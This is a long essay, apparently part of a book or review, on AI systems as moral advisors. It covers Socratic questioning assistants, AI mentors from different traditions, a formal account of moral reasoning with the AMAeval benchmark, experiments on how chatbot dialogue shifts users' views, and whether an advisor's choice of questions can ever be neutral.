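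Defenders of the older design can reply that an advisor should correct inconsistency, and sometimes it should. If Nadia gives her promise a weight of 0.6 after a good night and 0.3 after a bad one, the advisor would be right to point this out. But if the weight fell on the night the neighbour found her father in the street, she may have learned something about how keeping the promise would harm him. The advisor would have to distinguish these two kinds of change, and her choices alone might look the same in both. An advisor that updates her weights every time she wavers will agree with her whenever she is tired, while one that never updates them will keep giving the advice she would have wanted on the day she made the promise.

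## Advisors that question the user

A questioning advisor is modelled on Socrates, who asked people in Athens what courage or justice was and then found faults in their answers. Lara and Deckers take from him the idea that the other person answers first and then has to defend the answer. They also give the user the final word. They do not share Plato's belief that such questioning recovers knowledge from an earlier life, and they are not looking for definitions of the virtues. Their kind of advisor has no set of weights to keep up to date.

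Some earlier software for teaching ethics worked in a similar way. One program presented the case of Dax Cowart, a man with severe, painful burns who insisted on his right to stop the treatment imposed on him. Users watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. Periodically, the program asked them whether to let him die, then showed them material that might change their minds. The program could cover only the case its makers had prepared. Lara and Deckers wanted a system that could question people about any moral problem, and they listed six functions for it.

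### A conversation about the promise

Nadia begins by saying that she can't move her father, because she promised him she would never put him in a care home. The system asks what he meant by a care home. She remembers that his own mother died in one, on a long ward where hardly anyone had visitors, and she isn't sure he would have used the same term for the place with the free room. The system's function here is to provide conceptual clarity. People often use a word without noticing that it has several meanings, and the system would draw on dictionaries, records of usage and the work of ethicists to show them the differences. Dictionaries would not help Nadia much, because what matters is what she and her father meant by the term in one conversation years ago.

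Nadia says that whatever he meant, the move would kill him, because people with dementia go downhill as soon as they leave home. The system asks how she knows. She answers that a cousin's father died a month after he moved. The system points out that this is only one case, offers to look for studies of people at her father's stage, and asks how she would compare the risk of moving with the risk from the gas. Lara and Deckers call this empirical support. They argue that facts cannot fully verify a moral judgement but can refute one that rests on a false premise.

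Nadia then argues instead that a promise is a promise no matter how things turn out. Earlier that evening she defended selling her father's car despite her promise about driving, because he might have killed someone. The system reminds her of this and asks how the two cases differ. Checking an argument's logic includes spotting fallacies and contradictions, if necessary by writing the argument out in formal steps. Lara and Deckers also want the system to ask for an ultimate criterion that makes all the user's judgements coherent. This request goes beyond logic, because someone who accepts Ross's separate duties is not contradicting herself.

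Nadia suggests that the promise may have stopped counting when her father forgot it. The system asks whether she would say the same about a promise to bury him beside her mother. It tells her that many people think we owe something to those who can no longer remember what we promised them, and it describes how a utilitarian and a Kantian would each assess her claim. These responses test whether her claim is ethically plausible. Valid reasoning can lead to foolish conclusions, so a large departure from common sense is a reason to think again, although the system does not assume that common sense, the law or any theory is correct.

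At half past eleven, the system tells Nadia that, according to her watch, she has slept less than five hours a night for nine days, and asks whether she wants to decide this now. Lara and Deckers want the system to make users aware of personal limitations such as lack of sleep, hunger, exhaustion, hormone levels, drugs, heat and noise. The warning would help someone who is tired for one evening, but Nadia has been tired for months and may not sleep properly until her father has moved.

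Two days later she decides to move him. She thinks he was afraid of being left alone, and that she can still keep that part of the promise. The system now helps her carry out the decision by working out who could visit on which days and suggesting what to ask the home about its night staff. Lara and Deckers model this last function on software that helps doctors by comparing a patient's symptoms and history with medical databases. Practical advice can reopen the moral question. If nobody can visit on weekdays, Nadia loses much of her reason for thinking the move would respect the promise.

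The same questions could have led her to keep her father at home and pay for a night carer. In either case, she should now have reasons that she has tested and can explain to her brother, and perhaps some practice for the next decision.

### Why not ask a human teacher?

A good teacher could ask all these questions. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) considers why anyone would want a machine instead. He compares an assistant he calls SocrAI with an imagined human instructor who has philosophical training, access to the same databases and the same method.

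SocrAI would process more information than a human without tiring, and it could monitor the user's sleep and surroundings. It would also be available at any hour and in many languages, though Lara expected it to be expensive at first. He admitted that a human was much better at conversation, because the AI assistants of the time missed nuances and implied meanings. Language models have since removed most of that disadvantage.

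Lara also expects a machine to be more neutral than a person, provided that nobody manipulates it, though critics doubt that any choice of questions is neutral. He expects SocrAI to motivate people more than a human teacher would. With either teacher, users would reach their own conclusions and so care more about acting on them, but he thinks they would trust the machine's observations more because people believe machines lack many human weaknesses. Users could also interrupt SocrAI to ask where its information came from. Myers and Everett found less trust in AI advisors than Lara hoped for, although the advisors they studied gave recommendations instead of asking questions.

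Lara changed his mind about how friendly the assistant should be. In their joint paper, Lara and Deckers suggested that it could win people's trust by matching their personality and emotional state. Writing alone, Lara later rejected this, because users who become attached to an assistant may depend on it too much, and a malicious designer could manipulate them more easily. He wants SocrAI to have no human or animal form and not to imitate emotions. Some people would find it cold, but he expects them to get used to it, as they did to telephones and online shopping. He adds that shy or irritable people might find a cold machine easier to talk to than a teacher.

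His main addition to the six functions is help with cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what another person thinks and feels, whether or not one wants to help them. A virtual reality headset could put the user in that person's position. Nadia, for example, might find herself in a dark bedroom she does not recognise. Rossi, in *The Maieutic Machine*, suggests questions with a similar purpose, such as whose perspective may be missing and whether the user would reach the same conclusion in the place of the person most exposed to the risks. These questions cost almost nothing but rely on Nadia's imagination, while the headset relies on its designer's, and neither of them knows what dementia is like for her father.

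Lara's comparison is also rather idealised, because Nadia does not have a philosopher to talk to at half past eleven at night. Her likely alternatives are her husband, who needs to sleep, or nobody. But an old family friend might have known about the ward where her grandmother died, and could have asked about it even if Nadia had not mentioned it.

### Several voices instead of one

Volkman and Gabriels agree that moral improvement comes from dialogue, but they think one neutral questioner is a poor partner for it. They point out that Socrates had his own opinions and was not "a neutral librarian". They propose a set of AI mentors, each trained in a particular tradition, that argue with the user and with each other. One might speak for the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, another for Confucius and others for modern thinkers. The transcript would be like a growing book that the user co-writes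 and edits.

In Nadia's case, the Stoic mentor might ask which parts of the situation she can control. She cannot stop her father's dementia, but she can decide how she treats him. The Confucian mentor might object that this focuses too much on her own conduct and too little on what a daughter owes a parent, and ask whether she could still show him respect in a home run by strangers. A utilitarian mentor would probably bring up her daughter's schoolwork, which Nadia has not mentioned all evening. An advisor that mainly tests her own arguments might not have raised it.

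Such mentors no longer seem hard to build. Volkman and Gabriels report that in 2022 a version of GPT-3 trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett produced text that experts on Dennett often mistook for his own. They do not think it matters much that writing like Dennett is different from reasoning like him, because a book can improve its readers without being a moral agent. In their view, the mentors only have to make people think harder, and whether a given system does so is an empirical question.

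Volkman and Gabriels would judge success the way a teacher judges a philosophy student, by how clearly, cogently, profoundly and sensitively the user takes part in the discussion. This is a reasonable standard for a course, but some people who discuss ethics very well still treat others badly, for example by neglecting their parents. Volkman and Gabriels also accept that competing perspectives could make moral improvement harder, and that the discussion may end in *aporia*, the puzzlement that concludes many of Plato's dialogues. They see this as a philosopher's proper contribution, but Nadia would find it less welcome if the care home needed an answer by Friday.

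### A formal account

Lara and Deckers list what the system should check but do not say how it should reason from a value such as loyalty to a conclusion about a particular case. *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, by Alessio Galatolo and three colleagues, proposes four steps for this reasoning. Let *q* be a description of the dilemma.

1. The system identifies the actions that would be a response to the dilemma: R(*q*) = A.
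2. For each action *α* in A, it predicts the probable consequences: F(*α*) = C.
3. It turns each abstract value *v* into a precept for this case: ψ(*q*, *v*) = *p*. Some values have no bearing on a case and produce no precept.
4. It checks each consequence *c* against each precept: E(*p*, *c*) = 1 if the consequence satisfies the precept and 0 if it contradicts it.

For Nadia, the actions might be home care and the care home. One probable consequence of home care is that her father will be alone near the cooker at night, which contradicts the precept "protect him from serious injury" that care might produce. A consequence of the care home is that he will wake up among strangers, which contradicts the precept "do not leave him to face his illness among strangers" that loyalty might produce.

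The third step is abductive, meaning it reasons from a statement to something that would make the statement true. The system assumes that Nadia is loyal to her father in this situation and looks for what she would have to do to make that true. There is more than one possible answer: she might keep the exact words of her promise, or she might visit him every day in the home. The fourth step is deductive, because once the precept is fixed, the system only has to check whether a consequence agrees with it. Most of the moral interpretation therefore happens in the third step.

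None of the four steps combines the ones and zeros into a verdict, so Nadia still has to decide which precept matters more. But she does less of the reasoning than she would with Lara and Deckers's design, because the system derives the precepts for her. A designer could change this by turning the third step into a question, such as "What would loyalty to your father require of you now?" The fourth step is also crude, because it could give a zero to both a small risk of serious injury and a near certainty of it.

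### The AMAeval benchmark

Galatolo and colleagues built a benchmark called AMAeval to test how well language models handle the third and fourth steps. They used two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write dilemmas, precepts and arguments. In one dilemma, a doctor discovers that a terminally ill patient wants help to die. Judges from a pool of eight people with at least graduate-level education then rated the arguments.

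In one half of the benchmark, a model rates these arguments and scores well if its ratings agree with the judges'. In the other half, it writes its own arguments, and a smaller model trained on the judges' ratings scores them. Galatolo and colleagues tested 18 open models, which anyone can download, from the Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen families. The table shows the highest accuracy on each task.

| Task | Deriving a precept (abductive) | Checking a consequence (deductive) |
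| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating an argument | 41.6% | 70.7% |
| Writing an argument | 80.4% | 98.1% |

Models did worse on the abductive step in both rating and writing. Part of the gap in rating comes from the test itself, because the abductive task had five possible answers and the deductive task had two. Both writing tasks were marked pass or fail, so that comparison is fairer. However, the model that did the marking agreed with the human judges only 75% of the time, which makes the figure of 98.1% hard to interpret.

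The overall score averages the two halves and subtracts a penalty for ratings that are far from the judges'. Qwen 2.5-32B scored highest, with 62.19 out of 100, followed by Gemma 3-12B with 61.94. Both scored higher than the largest model in their own family. The models were worse at assessing arguments than at writing them, and a questioning advisor depends more on assessing, since its main job is to find weaknesses in what the user has said.

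These results are out of date, since the models tested came out in 2024 and early 2025. Galatolo and colleagues left out closed models, such as those behind the most popular chatbots. They also left out reasoning models, which write out long working before answering, because they thought this working often resembled a stream of consciousness more than proper reasoning. Even a perfect score would not show that a model could help anyone else to reason, because the benchmark involves no conversation with a user.

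### Trials of Socratic dialogue

Two groups of researchers have tested Socratic conversations on people. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) randomly assigned 400 adults in the United States to one of two conversations with the language model GPT-4.1. Half discussed intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong, in three four-minute stages. They explained the idea in their own words, applied it to situations the model gave them, and then thought of situations themselves. The model replied in 20 to 40 words and asked one open question at a time. The other half of the participants spent the same time talking about healthcare, firefighters or whether cats are better than dogs.

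Participants answered a six-item questionnaire before the conversation, immediately after it and two weeks later. On a scale from 1 to 7, the humility group's average rose by 0.26 points and the control group's by 0.07, a difference of 0.19. In the humility group, 14.5% of people improved by more than measurement error could easily explain, compared with 4.5% of the control group. The difference was still 0.19 after two weeks, and it did not detectably depend on participants' politics or personality.

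Mahjabin and Baten describe the effect as moderate, with a standardised size of 0.46. That figure compares the difference with how much people's scores changed during the experiment, and they changed little. The effect is only about a quarter of a standard deviation when compared with how much people differed from each other at the start. Still, the result is notable because a twelve-minute conversation had a measurable effect two weeks later, while a five-week philosophy course and a week-long philosophy summer camp had both failed to raise intellectual humility reliably.

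It is less clear what changed. The conversation taught people that intellectual humility means knowing the limits of one's knowledge, being open to opposing views and revising beliefs when the evidence is strong. They then filled in a questionnaire, agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong". Some people may only have learned which answers a humble person gives. Mahjabin and Baten reply that a behavioural test would be hard to design, because someone who is polite in an argument may just dislike conflict. They also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the questions from that of the three-stage lesson. The model's manner may also have had an effect, since they instructed it to be friendly and accepting, the opposite of what Lara recommends.

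The other trials were larger and dealt with questions that are both political and moral. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper published by Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants. The first concerned gun regulation and mental illness. Under its registered plan, *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025), a language model would ask people open questions about their position without giving answers or opinions. Other groups would write a paragraph on their own, talk to a model about their feelings, have a model correct their grammar, or wait. The wait would last two minutes because the Socratic conversation took about that long on average.

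People with extreme positions moderated their views more after the Socratic dialogue than after the reflective writing, the talk about feelings or the grammar correction. The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handgun regulation and voter identity checks. Again, people with extreme positions moved towards the middle, most of all on abortion. They also gave more money to causes associated with the other side and endorsed fewer extreme comments. Participants in the Socratic dialogue felt as free to make up their own minds as those in the other groups.

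An analysis of the conversations in *Beyond argumentation* found that people moderated their views because they gave more thought to other perspectives. Their arguments did not improve, although Lara and Deckers would have expected better arguments to be what changed people's minds. This fits Volkman and Gabriels's emphasis on hearing other points of view better than it fits the idea of a logic coach. After a month, some effects had lasted and others had not, and views on issues that people had not discussed changed very little. This is evidence against the hope that users will learn a general skill, though two minutes of questions is a weak test.

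Neither set of trials measured whether anyone's moral judgement got better. People who admit that they may be wrong should find it easier to correct a mistake, but they may also give up a view that was right. Moving towards the middle is an improvement only when the extreme position was mistaken. An American in 1850 who stopped demanding the abolition of slavery and came to favour a compromise would have become more moderate by moving from a correct view to a mistaken one. To measure improvement directly, researchers would need cases with answers that they were entitled to treat as correct, which again raises McGrath's problem about recognising a moral expert.

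### What the questions cost

Nadia's conversation took an evening, followed by two days of thinking, while a verdict would have taken seconds. That much time makes sense for a decision that will shape the rest of her father's life, but not for choosing eggs. Volkman and Gabriels accept that in urgent cases speed can matter more than other values, sometimes even accuracy. A surgeon with a few minutes to allocate a kidney has no time to explain what he means by need. He could work through such questions in advance, but that would help only with the kinds of case he had thought of.

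Some problems have an urgent part that the user can deal with separately. Nadia can get the gas cut off tonight and leave the promise until the weekend. A sensible questioning advisor would suggest this before asking about the meaning of "care home". That suggestion would be advice, and in an emergency the advisor should stop asking questions and tell her what to do.

The questions also take effort, and people may not enjoy them. In Plato's early dialogues, Socrates' partners often become tense and hostile. Lara hopes that users will be more cooperative if they see that the assistant is not promoting a doctrine, but he concedes that only people who already place some value on an examined life will be willing to take part. Those who most need to question their views may therefore be the least likely to use it. Both sets of trials paid people to take part, whereas Nadia could close the conversation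 at any point and get an answer from another chatbot. The effort might at least build skill, which experiments with AI tutors have begun to test. Children could gain more from such practice but could also be easier to influence. Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People* quotes a researcher who would be more protective of children because they are still developing.

A person can also reason well and reach a terrible conclusion. Suppose Nadia's brother wants to put their father in the cheapest home in the county, which inspectors have criticised for leaving residents in wet beds. He argues that their father forgets any discomfort within minutes, and that the money saved would pay for the grandchildren's education. When the system asks whether he would accept the same treatment himself, he says yes. He has the facts right, defines his terms and holds principles that do not conflict. The system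 tells him that most people would find his conclusion appalling, but he already knew that, and he leaves the conversation with the same view and a better defence of it.

Lara anticipates the objection that his assistant would train sophists, people who can argue for anything. He replies that consistency, clear concepts and respect for the facts are demanding standards, and that many widely held moral positions would not meet them. Prejudices that rest on false beliefs about other people do fail these standards, but Nadia's brother has no false belief for the system to correct. Volkman and Gabriels discuss a similar objection, that a neutral system may only make someone with bad values more consistently wrong. They think clarity and consistency help people whose values are roughly right, and that someone without such values could improve only by obeying the machine.

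A purely questioning advisor therefore has nothing more to offer the brother, and its sixth function makes matters worse. Once he has decided, the system is supposed to help him carry out his decision by finding the cheap home and filling in the forms. If it refuses, their father may be safer, but the system has then acted on its own moral judgement.

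## Whether a questioning advisor can be neutral

The main claim for questioning advisors is that they commit the user to no values, and refusing to help Nadia's brother would be hard to reconcile with that. Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, calls this type "value-open" and holds that it imposes no values on anyone. This matters, according to Lara, because if a designer's values heavily direct a dialogue, the values a person holds at the end are not really her own. But an advisor can direct a conversation through its choice of questions, even if it refuses nothing.

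The argument against neutrality runs as follows:

1. A conversation is finite, so the advisor has to raise some considerations, leave out others and put them in some order.
2. What it raises, and when, changes how much each consideration counts for the user.
3. A conversation that changes how much the considerations count is not neutral between the verdicts that depend on them.
4. So no conversation with a questioning advisor is neutral.

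The first premise is hard to deny, because Nadia has one evening and many things could be relevant to her father's life. The second is a claim about psychology, and the third depends on what "neutral" means.

### Two polite conversations

Suppose two advisors each ask Nadia five questions and then ask what she thinks she should do.

| First advisor | Second advisor |
| --- | --- |
| What could have happened on the nights your father left the gas on? | What was your father afraid of when he asked for the promise? |
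| How has your daughter's schoolwork changed since he became ill? | Have you tried cutting off the gas, or paying for a night carer? |
| How much longer can your husband sit up every other night? | How might your father feel when he wakes up in a room he doesn't know? |
| If your father had foreseen all this, what would he have wanted for his granddaughter? | He can no longer release you from the promise. Should that make it easier to break? |
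| Would you blame a friend who moved her father in this situation? | Would you want your daughter to keep a promise like this to you? |

All ten questions are polite and relevant, and none contains a recommendation. Both advisors ask about facts, ask Nadia to imagine how things look to someone else, and test her answer on a similar case. Yet she could easily finish the first conversation ready to move her father and the second determined to keep him at home.

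The questions would not have to change her values much. On the scores used earlier for the weighted sum, the care home wins by 0.56 to 0.52 if her promise has a weight of 0.35, and home care wins by the same margin if the promise has a weight of 0.40. Someone with a firm view could answer either set of questions and keep that view, but people who ask for advice are often close to the point where a small change in weight reverses the verdict.

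Opinion polls show that questions can sway people's answers outside invented cases. In the 1980s British sitcom *Yes, Prime Minister*, a civil servant explains how leading questions could produce opposite poll results on bringing back national service. Ipsos' *Yes Prime Minister, questionnaire design matters* describes a February 2024 poll that put the script's questions to 2,158 adults in Great Britain. Half first answered questions about topics such as youth unemployment, teenage crime and discipline in schools, and the other half about the danger of war, the spread of weapons and teaching young people to kill. Brody (2024) reports in *Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter* that the first group favoured national service by 45% to 38%, while the second opposed it by 48% to 34%.

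Some of that difference may come from the last question, which was also worded differently. The first group was asked whether they would favour national service and the second whether they would oppose it, so a tendency to say yes would widen the gap. Wording alone can have large effects. When YouGov compared leading questions with a neutral one about leaving the European Convention on Human Rights, the leading wordings moved answers by 18 points in one direction and 13 in the other.

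The order of questions can affect the answers even when the wording stays the same. In an American poll that Brody cites, 50% of people called Bill Clinton honest when that question came first, and noticeably more did when it followed a question about Al Gore. For Gore, the figure was 68% when his question came first and lower when it came second. An advisor that asked Nadia all ten questions would therefore still have to decide which to ask first.

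Brody thinks that such results defy classical probability. If *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on are the possible sets of answers to the earlier questions, then

P(yes) = P(yes | *A*₁) P(*A*₁) + P(yes | *A*₂) P(*A*₂) + …

and the total should be the same whichever earlier questions a pollster asks. Brody looks to the mathematics of quantum theory for an explanation, though the standard quantum model does not fit the national service poll either. A simpler explanation is that the equation assumes the earlier questions leave people's opinions as they were, and they don't. Many respondents probably had no settled view on national service until somebody asked. Nadia has thought about her father far more than that, and she can argue with an advisor or take two days to decide, so questions may affect her less. But she is consulting it because her view is unsettled.

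### Three senses of neutrality

Political philosophers have had similar trouble with the idea of a neutral state. Gaus, in *Liberal Neutrality*, notes that they usually distinguish a limit on the reasons a state may give for its actions from "consequential neutrality", which concerns the effects of those actions, and that the word has many more meanings than this. Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim, of procedure and of effect. Applied to an advisor, they would mean the following:

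- *Neutrality of aim*: nobody designed the system to favour a particular verdict or moral outlook.
- *Neutrality of procedure*: the system chooses its questions by rules that people can accept whatever their moral outlook.
- *Neutrality of effect*: the conversation makes no verdict more likely than it would otherwise have been.

The two conversations with Nadia show that an advisor will often lack neutrality of effect. This is a weak criticism, because an advisor that had such neutrality would be useless. If the advisor finds studies showing that the move is less risky than Nadia feared, she becomes more likely to move her father, as she should. It is also unclear what "otherwise" refers to. Without the advisor, Nadia might have decided alone at midnight or asked her exhausted husband, and neither would be a neutral point of comparison.

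Neutrality of aim is achievable, and it is the only one of the three kinds that Rawls claimed for his theory of justice. But it guarantees very little, because either column of questions could come from a system whose designers had no opinion about care homes.

Lara's own claim is mainly about procedure. The assistant would have no substantive values, meaning views about what is good or right, but it would be openly committed to consistency, clear concepts and respect for the facts. These rules allow the advisor to ask about either the daughter's schoolwork or the father's fear, so something else has to decide which it asks about. In a large language model, that is mostly its training. Lara also wants the assistant to learn from experience, and mentions that it might learn to let a user finish an imprecise argument rather than correct it at once. Lara sees little danger in this, since the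 system is only meant to improve the user's reasoning. But a system that can learn when to say nothing has considerable room to influence the outcome.

Lara understands autonomy as self-determination, in which a person thinks her values over, identifies with them and has the resolve to act on them. Autonomy in this sense cannot require neutrality of effect, or Nadia would lose hers whenever someone told her a relevant fact. It doesn't strictly require neutrality of aim either. A friend who says "I think you should move him, and here is why" leaves her free to disagree. A friend who held the same opinion but claimed to have none, and asked only the questions in the first column, would be treating her worse. Autonomy seems to require that Nadia can see how the conversation is influencing her and can push back before she decides. An advisor could fail to meet this requirement even if nobody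 intended to steer her.

### The "thinking partner" experiment

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether an advisor that makes no recommendation still changes what people value. In their preregistered experiment, 200 adults in the United States each wrote advice on three real dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. In one, a 23-year-old man has signed a lease on a place two hours from home, although his family relies on him for half the rent and most of the care of a younger sibling with a learning disability. The others were about a better job in another city and a teenager whose stepfather wants him to study law.

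After each dilemma, participants rated how much they resembled 19 short descriptions of people with different values. Rahman and colleagues grouped the values into four families. Openness to change (*O*) and self-enhancement (*E*), which includes achievement and power, are personal values. Conservation (*C*), which includes tradition and security, and self-transcendence (*T*), or concern for others, are social values. Each family's score is relative to the participant's average rating, and the outcome was

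personal focus = (4*O* + 3*E*)/7 − (5*C* + 5*T*)/10,

where the multipliers are the numbers of descriptions in each family. A score of zero means equal weight on personal and social values.

Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 50 people talked to ChatGPT, 50 to Claude and 50 to Gemini, without knowing which model it was. All three models had the same instructions, which were to act as a "thinking partner" and not to advocate values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. Every conversation opened with the same message, which asked for the main considerations. Participants then wrote whatever they liked, sending at least five messages unless they reached the ten-minute limit. The remaining 50 people, the control group, read about 350 words of AI-written text on the same dilemma, with the same "thinking partner" label, but could not reply.

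All four groups began slightly on the social side. After the second dilemma, the three groups that had talked to a model had moved to the personal side. Relative to the control group's change, the shift was 0.43 points for ChatGPT (*d* = 0.51 standard deviations), 0.38 for Claude (*d* = 0.46) and 0.31 for Gemini (*d* = 0.37). By the end of the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the differences from the control group were close to zero.

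Most of the shift came from self-enhancement. People's own success became more important to them relative to everything else, though they did not report caring much less about others. Their opinions of the models did not predict who shifted. Participants also reused words and ideas from their own conversations, but the advice did not become more alike across participants. Rahman and colleagues conclude that "non-directive support can still be normatively directional".

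The control group had the same dilemmas, questionnaires and interface, and read AI text too, so none of these can explain the difference between the groups. But the groups that talked to a live model spent nearly four minutes longer on the task and had to put their thoughts into words. Thinking about the dilemma for longer might have had the same effect without any AI. The live models could also bring up new considerations, while the control text only restated those already in the dilemma.

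The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against neutrality than it first appears. The argument against neutrality is that the selection of considerations changes what people weigh, but Rahman and colleagues did not measure whether the models raised personal considerations more often than social ones. They suspect that the models passed on the individualism of the Western cultures that shaped them, which fits earlier audits of what such models write but remains a guess. The models also did more than ask questions, since every conversation began with a request for things to weigh.

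The experiment also doesn't show that anyone reached a different verdict, because nobody scored which side the advice took. Even if verdicts did change, they might have improved. A young man who has spent years looking after his family may need someone to remind him that his own life counts. It is also unclear how far the result applies to Nadia, who would be deciding for herself rather than advising a stranger.

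If it does apply, a shift that soon fades could decide the outcome for someone who signs the admission form at the end of the conversation, but probably not for someone who waits two days. This is a little uncertain because participants moved on to a new dilemma, and returning to the old one might have brought the shift back.

Rahman and colleagues cite one earlier study as evidence that a neutral chatbot can change people's preferences. In that study, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people discussed American defence spending with a chatbot. Two versions of the chatbot tried to persuade people, and a third had instructions to ask balanced questions and stay neutral. Support for spending fell by 0.25 on an eight-point scale among people who used the neutral version. This is weak evidence for the claim,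 because the change was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the fall might have come from thinking about the subject.

### Socratic nudges

If questions influence people anyway, perhaps an advisor should use that influence well. A nudge makes one choice more likely without removing the others or making them much harder or more expensive to choose, as when a cafeteria puts fruit where people see it first. Lara objects to nudges that exploit mental shortcuts to push people towards a designer's values, and considers them more dangerous in a system that learns about its user and keeps adjusting them. But Lara seems to accept nudges that prompt reflection, such as a suggestion to wait before acting.

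Supporters of the Socratic assistant have developed this into a proposal for "Socratic nudges". They argue that a nudge is manipulative if it serves criteria foreign to the user, hides what it is doing or wears down the user's resistance. To respect autonomy, it must therefore meet three conditions:

- It serves the user's own criteria and not somebody else's.
- The user can work out its purpose and method without much effort, and early enough to object.
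- The user can easily resist it.

They think several nudges would be acceptable. A coloured light could show Nadia whether she is in a fit state to decide. When she dismisses evidence too quickly, the system could point out how reliable the source is. It could also remind her of something she said earlier, which takes advantage of people's wish to seem consistent but does so to make them think.

They reject using subtle wording to make users less sure of themselves, even though a Socratic assistant is supposed to encourage doubt. Users would notice such wording, if at all, only after it had worked. They compare it to road markings that make drivers feel they are going faster, so that drivers brake before knowing why.

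This standard is demanding, and it rightly rules out an advisor that words its questions to get a particular answer. It is harder to apply to unplanned framing, because every question has some wording and Nadia can't detect the influence of a question that the system never asked. The proposal also treats the first condition as already met on the grounds that the assistant is neutral, so if its neutrality is in doubt, we can't assume that the condition is met.

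Defenders answer the problem of selection by arguing that attention is limited, so an advisor that directs it to what matters helps people govern themselves. That is true, but somebody has to judge what matters. For example, if the system's reminder about Nadia's earlier statements mentions that she sold her father's car despite a promise, she will be readier to break this one. If it instead mentions that she still means to keep her promise to bury him beside her mother, she will be less ready. Both reminders would be accurate and easy to understand, and both appeal to consistency.

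### Disclosure, more voices and open values

One remedy is to tell users about the slant. Industry rules require British polling companies to do something similar by publishing all the relevant questions in the order they asked them. Ipsos compares this to a public peer review. It works because outsiders can see which questions came first and think of others that could have been asked. Nadia also has a record of the questions she was asked, but she is in the middle of the conversation and may not notice what is missing.

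A general warning about an advisor's slant would probably do little. Rahman and colleagues cite experiments in which people wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side of a debate. Most did not notice its influence, and warnings did not reduce it. Developers may also not know what the slant is, since the instructions in Rahman and colleagues' experiment named no values. A more specific disclosure might work better, and researchers could test this. For example, Nadia would know what to ask for next if the advisor told her, "I have asked you four questions about safety and one about the promise."

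Another remedy is to use several voices, such as the AI mentors from different traditions that Volkman and Gabriels propose. Berber thinks this preserves neutrality, because each voice has its own values but users can compare them and accept none. But someone still chooses the voices and decides which speaks first. If all the voices run on similar models, they may also share a slant. Rahman and colleagues used three models from different companies, and users' values moved in almost the same direction with each. Berber worries that many conflicting voices could leave users overwhelmed and undecided, or convinced that no moral answer is better than another.

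Setting the questions herself would give Nadia more control, but she would tend to ask about what is already on her mind, and an advisor is useful partly because it asks about other things. Participants in the thinking-partner experiment could steer their conversations after the first message, and their values still shifted.

Nadia could instead choose a rule for the questions. Rossi suggests that a system might ask users which perspective challenges their existing view, invite them to object to their own position, or ask what they would decide if one fact changed. If Nadia told the advisor always to question whichever option she preferred, it would ask about the promise when she leaned towards the care home and about the gas when she leaned towards keeping her father at home. That would make the two columns much less one-sided. But the rule would not suit every case. Nadia's brother should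 face harder questions about the care home with the wet beds than about a decent one, and an advisor that argued equally hard against both would treat a bad option as a reasonable one.

The last remedy is to state the advisor's values instead of claiming it has none. Lara does this in part by admitting a commitment to procedural values such as consistency and respect for the facts, which are easy to defend because few people want to reason badly. But Lara also holds that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal standpoint, which gives equal consideration to everyone's beliefs and interests. That is a substantive view of morality, and many people who believe they have special duties to their parents would dispute it. An advisor built on it might keep asking Nadia why her father's wishes should count for more than those of any other old man with dementia.

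A complete list would also include the advisor's assumptions about what is relevant, such as that it should ask about children in the household even if the user doesn't mention them. The questioning advisor would then look a little more like the verdict-giving type, because it would start from some values that Nadia did not choose, though she would still do the weighing herself. If the advisor told her at the start that it gives everyone's interests equal consideration, she could object that he is her father and make it defend that principle.

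## How competent and stable chatbots' moral advice is

An advisor can state its values openly and still apply them badly. This matters especially for general-purpose chatbots, because one chatbot can act as any of the three types of advisor, depending on what Nadia asks. Each role takes some moral competence. To reach a verdict, the chatbot has to weigh everything that matters. To apply Nadia's ranking, it has to judge what counts as keeping a promise. To ask good questions, it has to identify what she has overlooked.

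Researchers have judged chatbots' moral advice by how highly people rate it, how good its reasoning is, and whether it stays the same when nothing relevant changes. A chatbot can do well on one of these standards without doing well on the others. For example, a chatbot that told everyone to keep every promise would give stable advice, but its reasoning would be poor. Most of the tested models now have newer successors, so the scores are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it goes wrong today.

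### Advice that people rate highly

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas in "The Ethicist", a column in the New York Times. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared his advice with that of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. The raters judged GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In the team's other study, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of human participants.

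Scientific American quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks such results need "a grain of salt" because the column's questions are so difficult. Raters have no answer key for questions that hard, so their ratings measure only how expert the advice seems, or "perceived" expertise, as the paper's title puts it. The ratings are still some evidence of quality, because people can often recognise a bad argument, and 900 readers would probably have noticed if GPT-4o had recommended something cruel.

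How people judge advice also depends on how it is written. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 adults in the United States to rate pairs of answers about why an act was or was not wrong. University students had written one answer in each pair and GPT-4 the other. Without knowing who wrote which, people rated GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the advantage to style. If that is right, the raters were partly rewarding polished prose. This explanation may not apply to Dillion and colleagues' study, since Appiah is a professional writer. But a columnist also has to interest readers who don't share the problem, which may make his advice seem less helpful than an answer that only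 advises.

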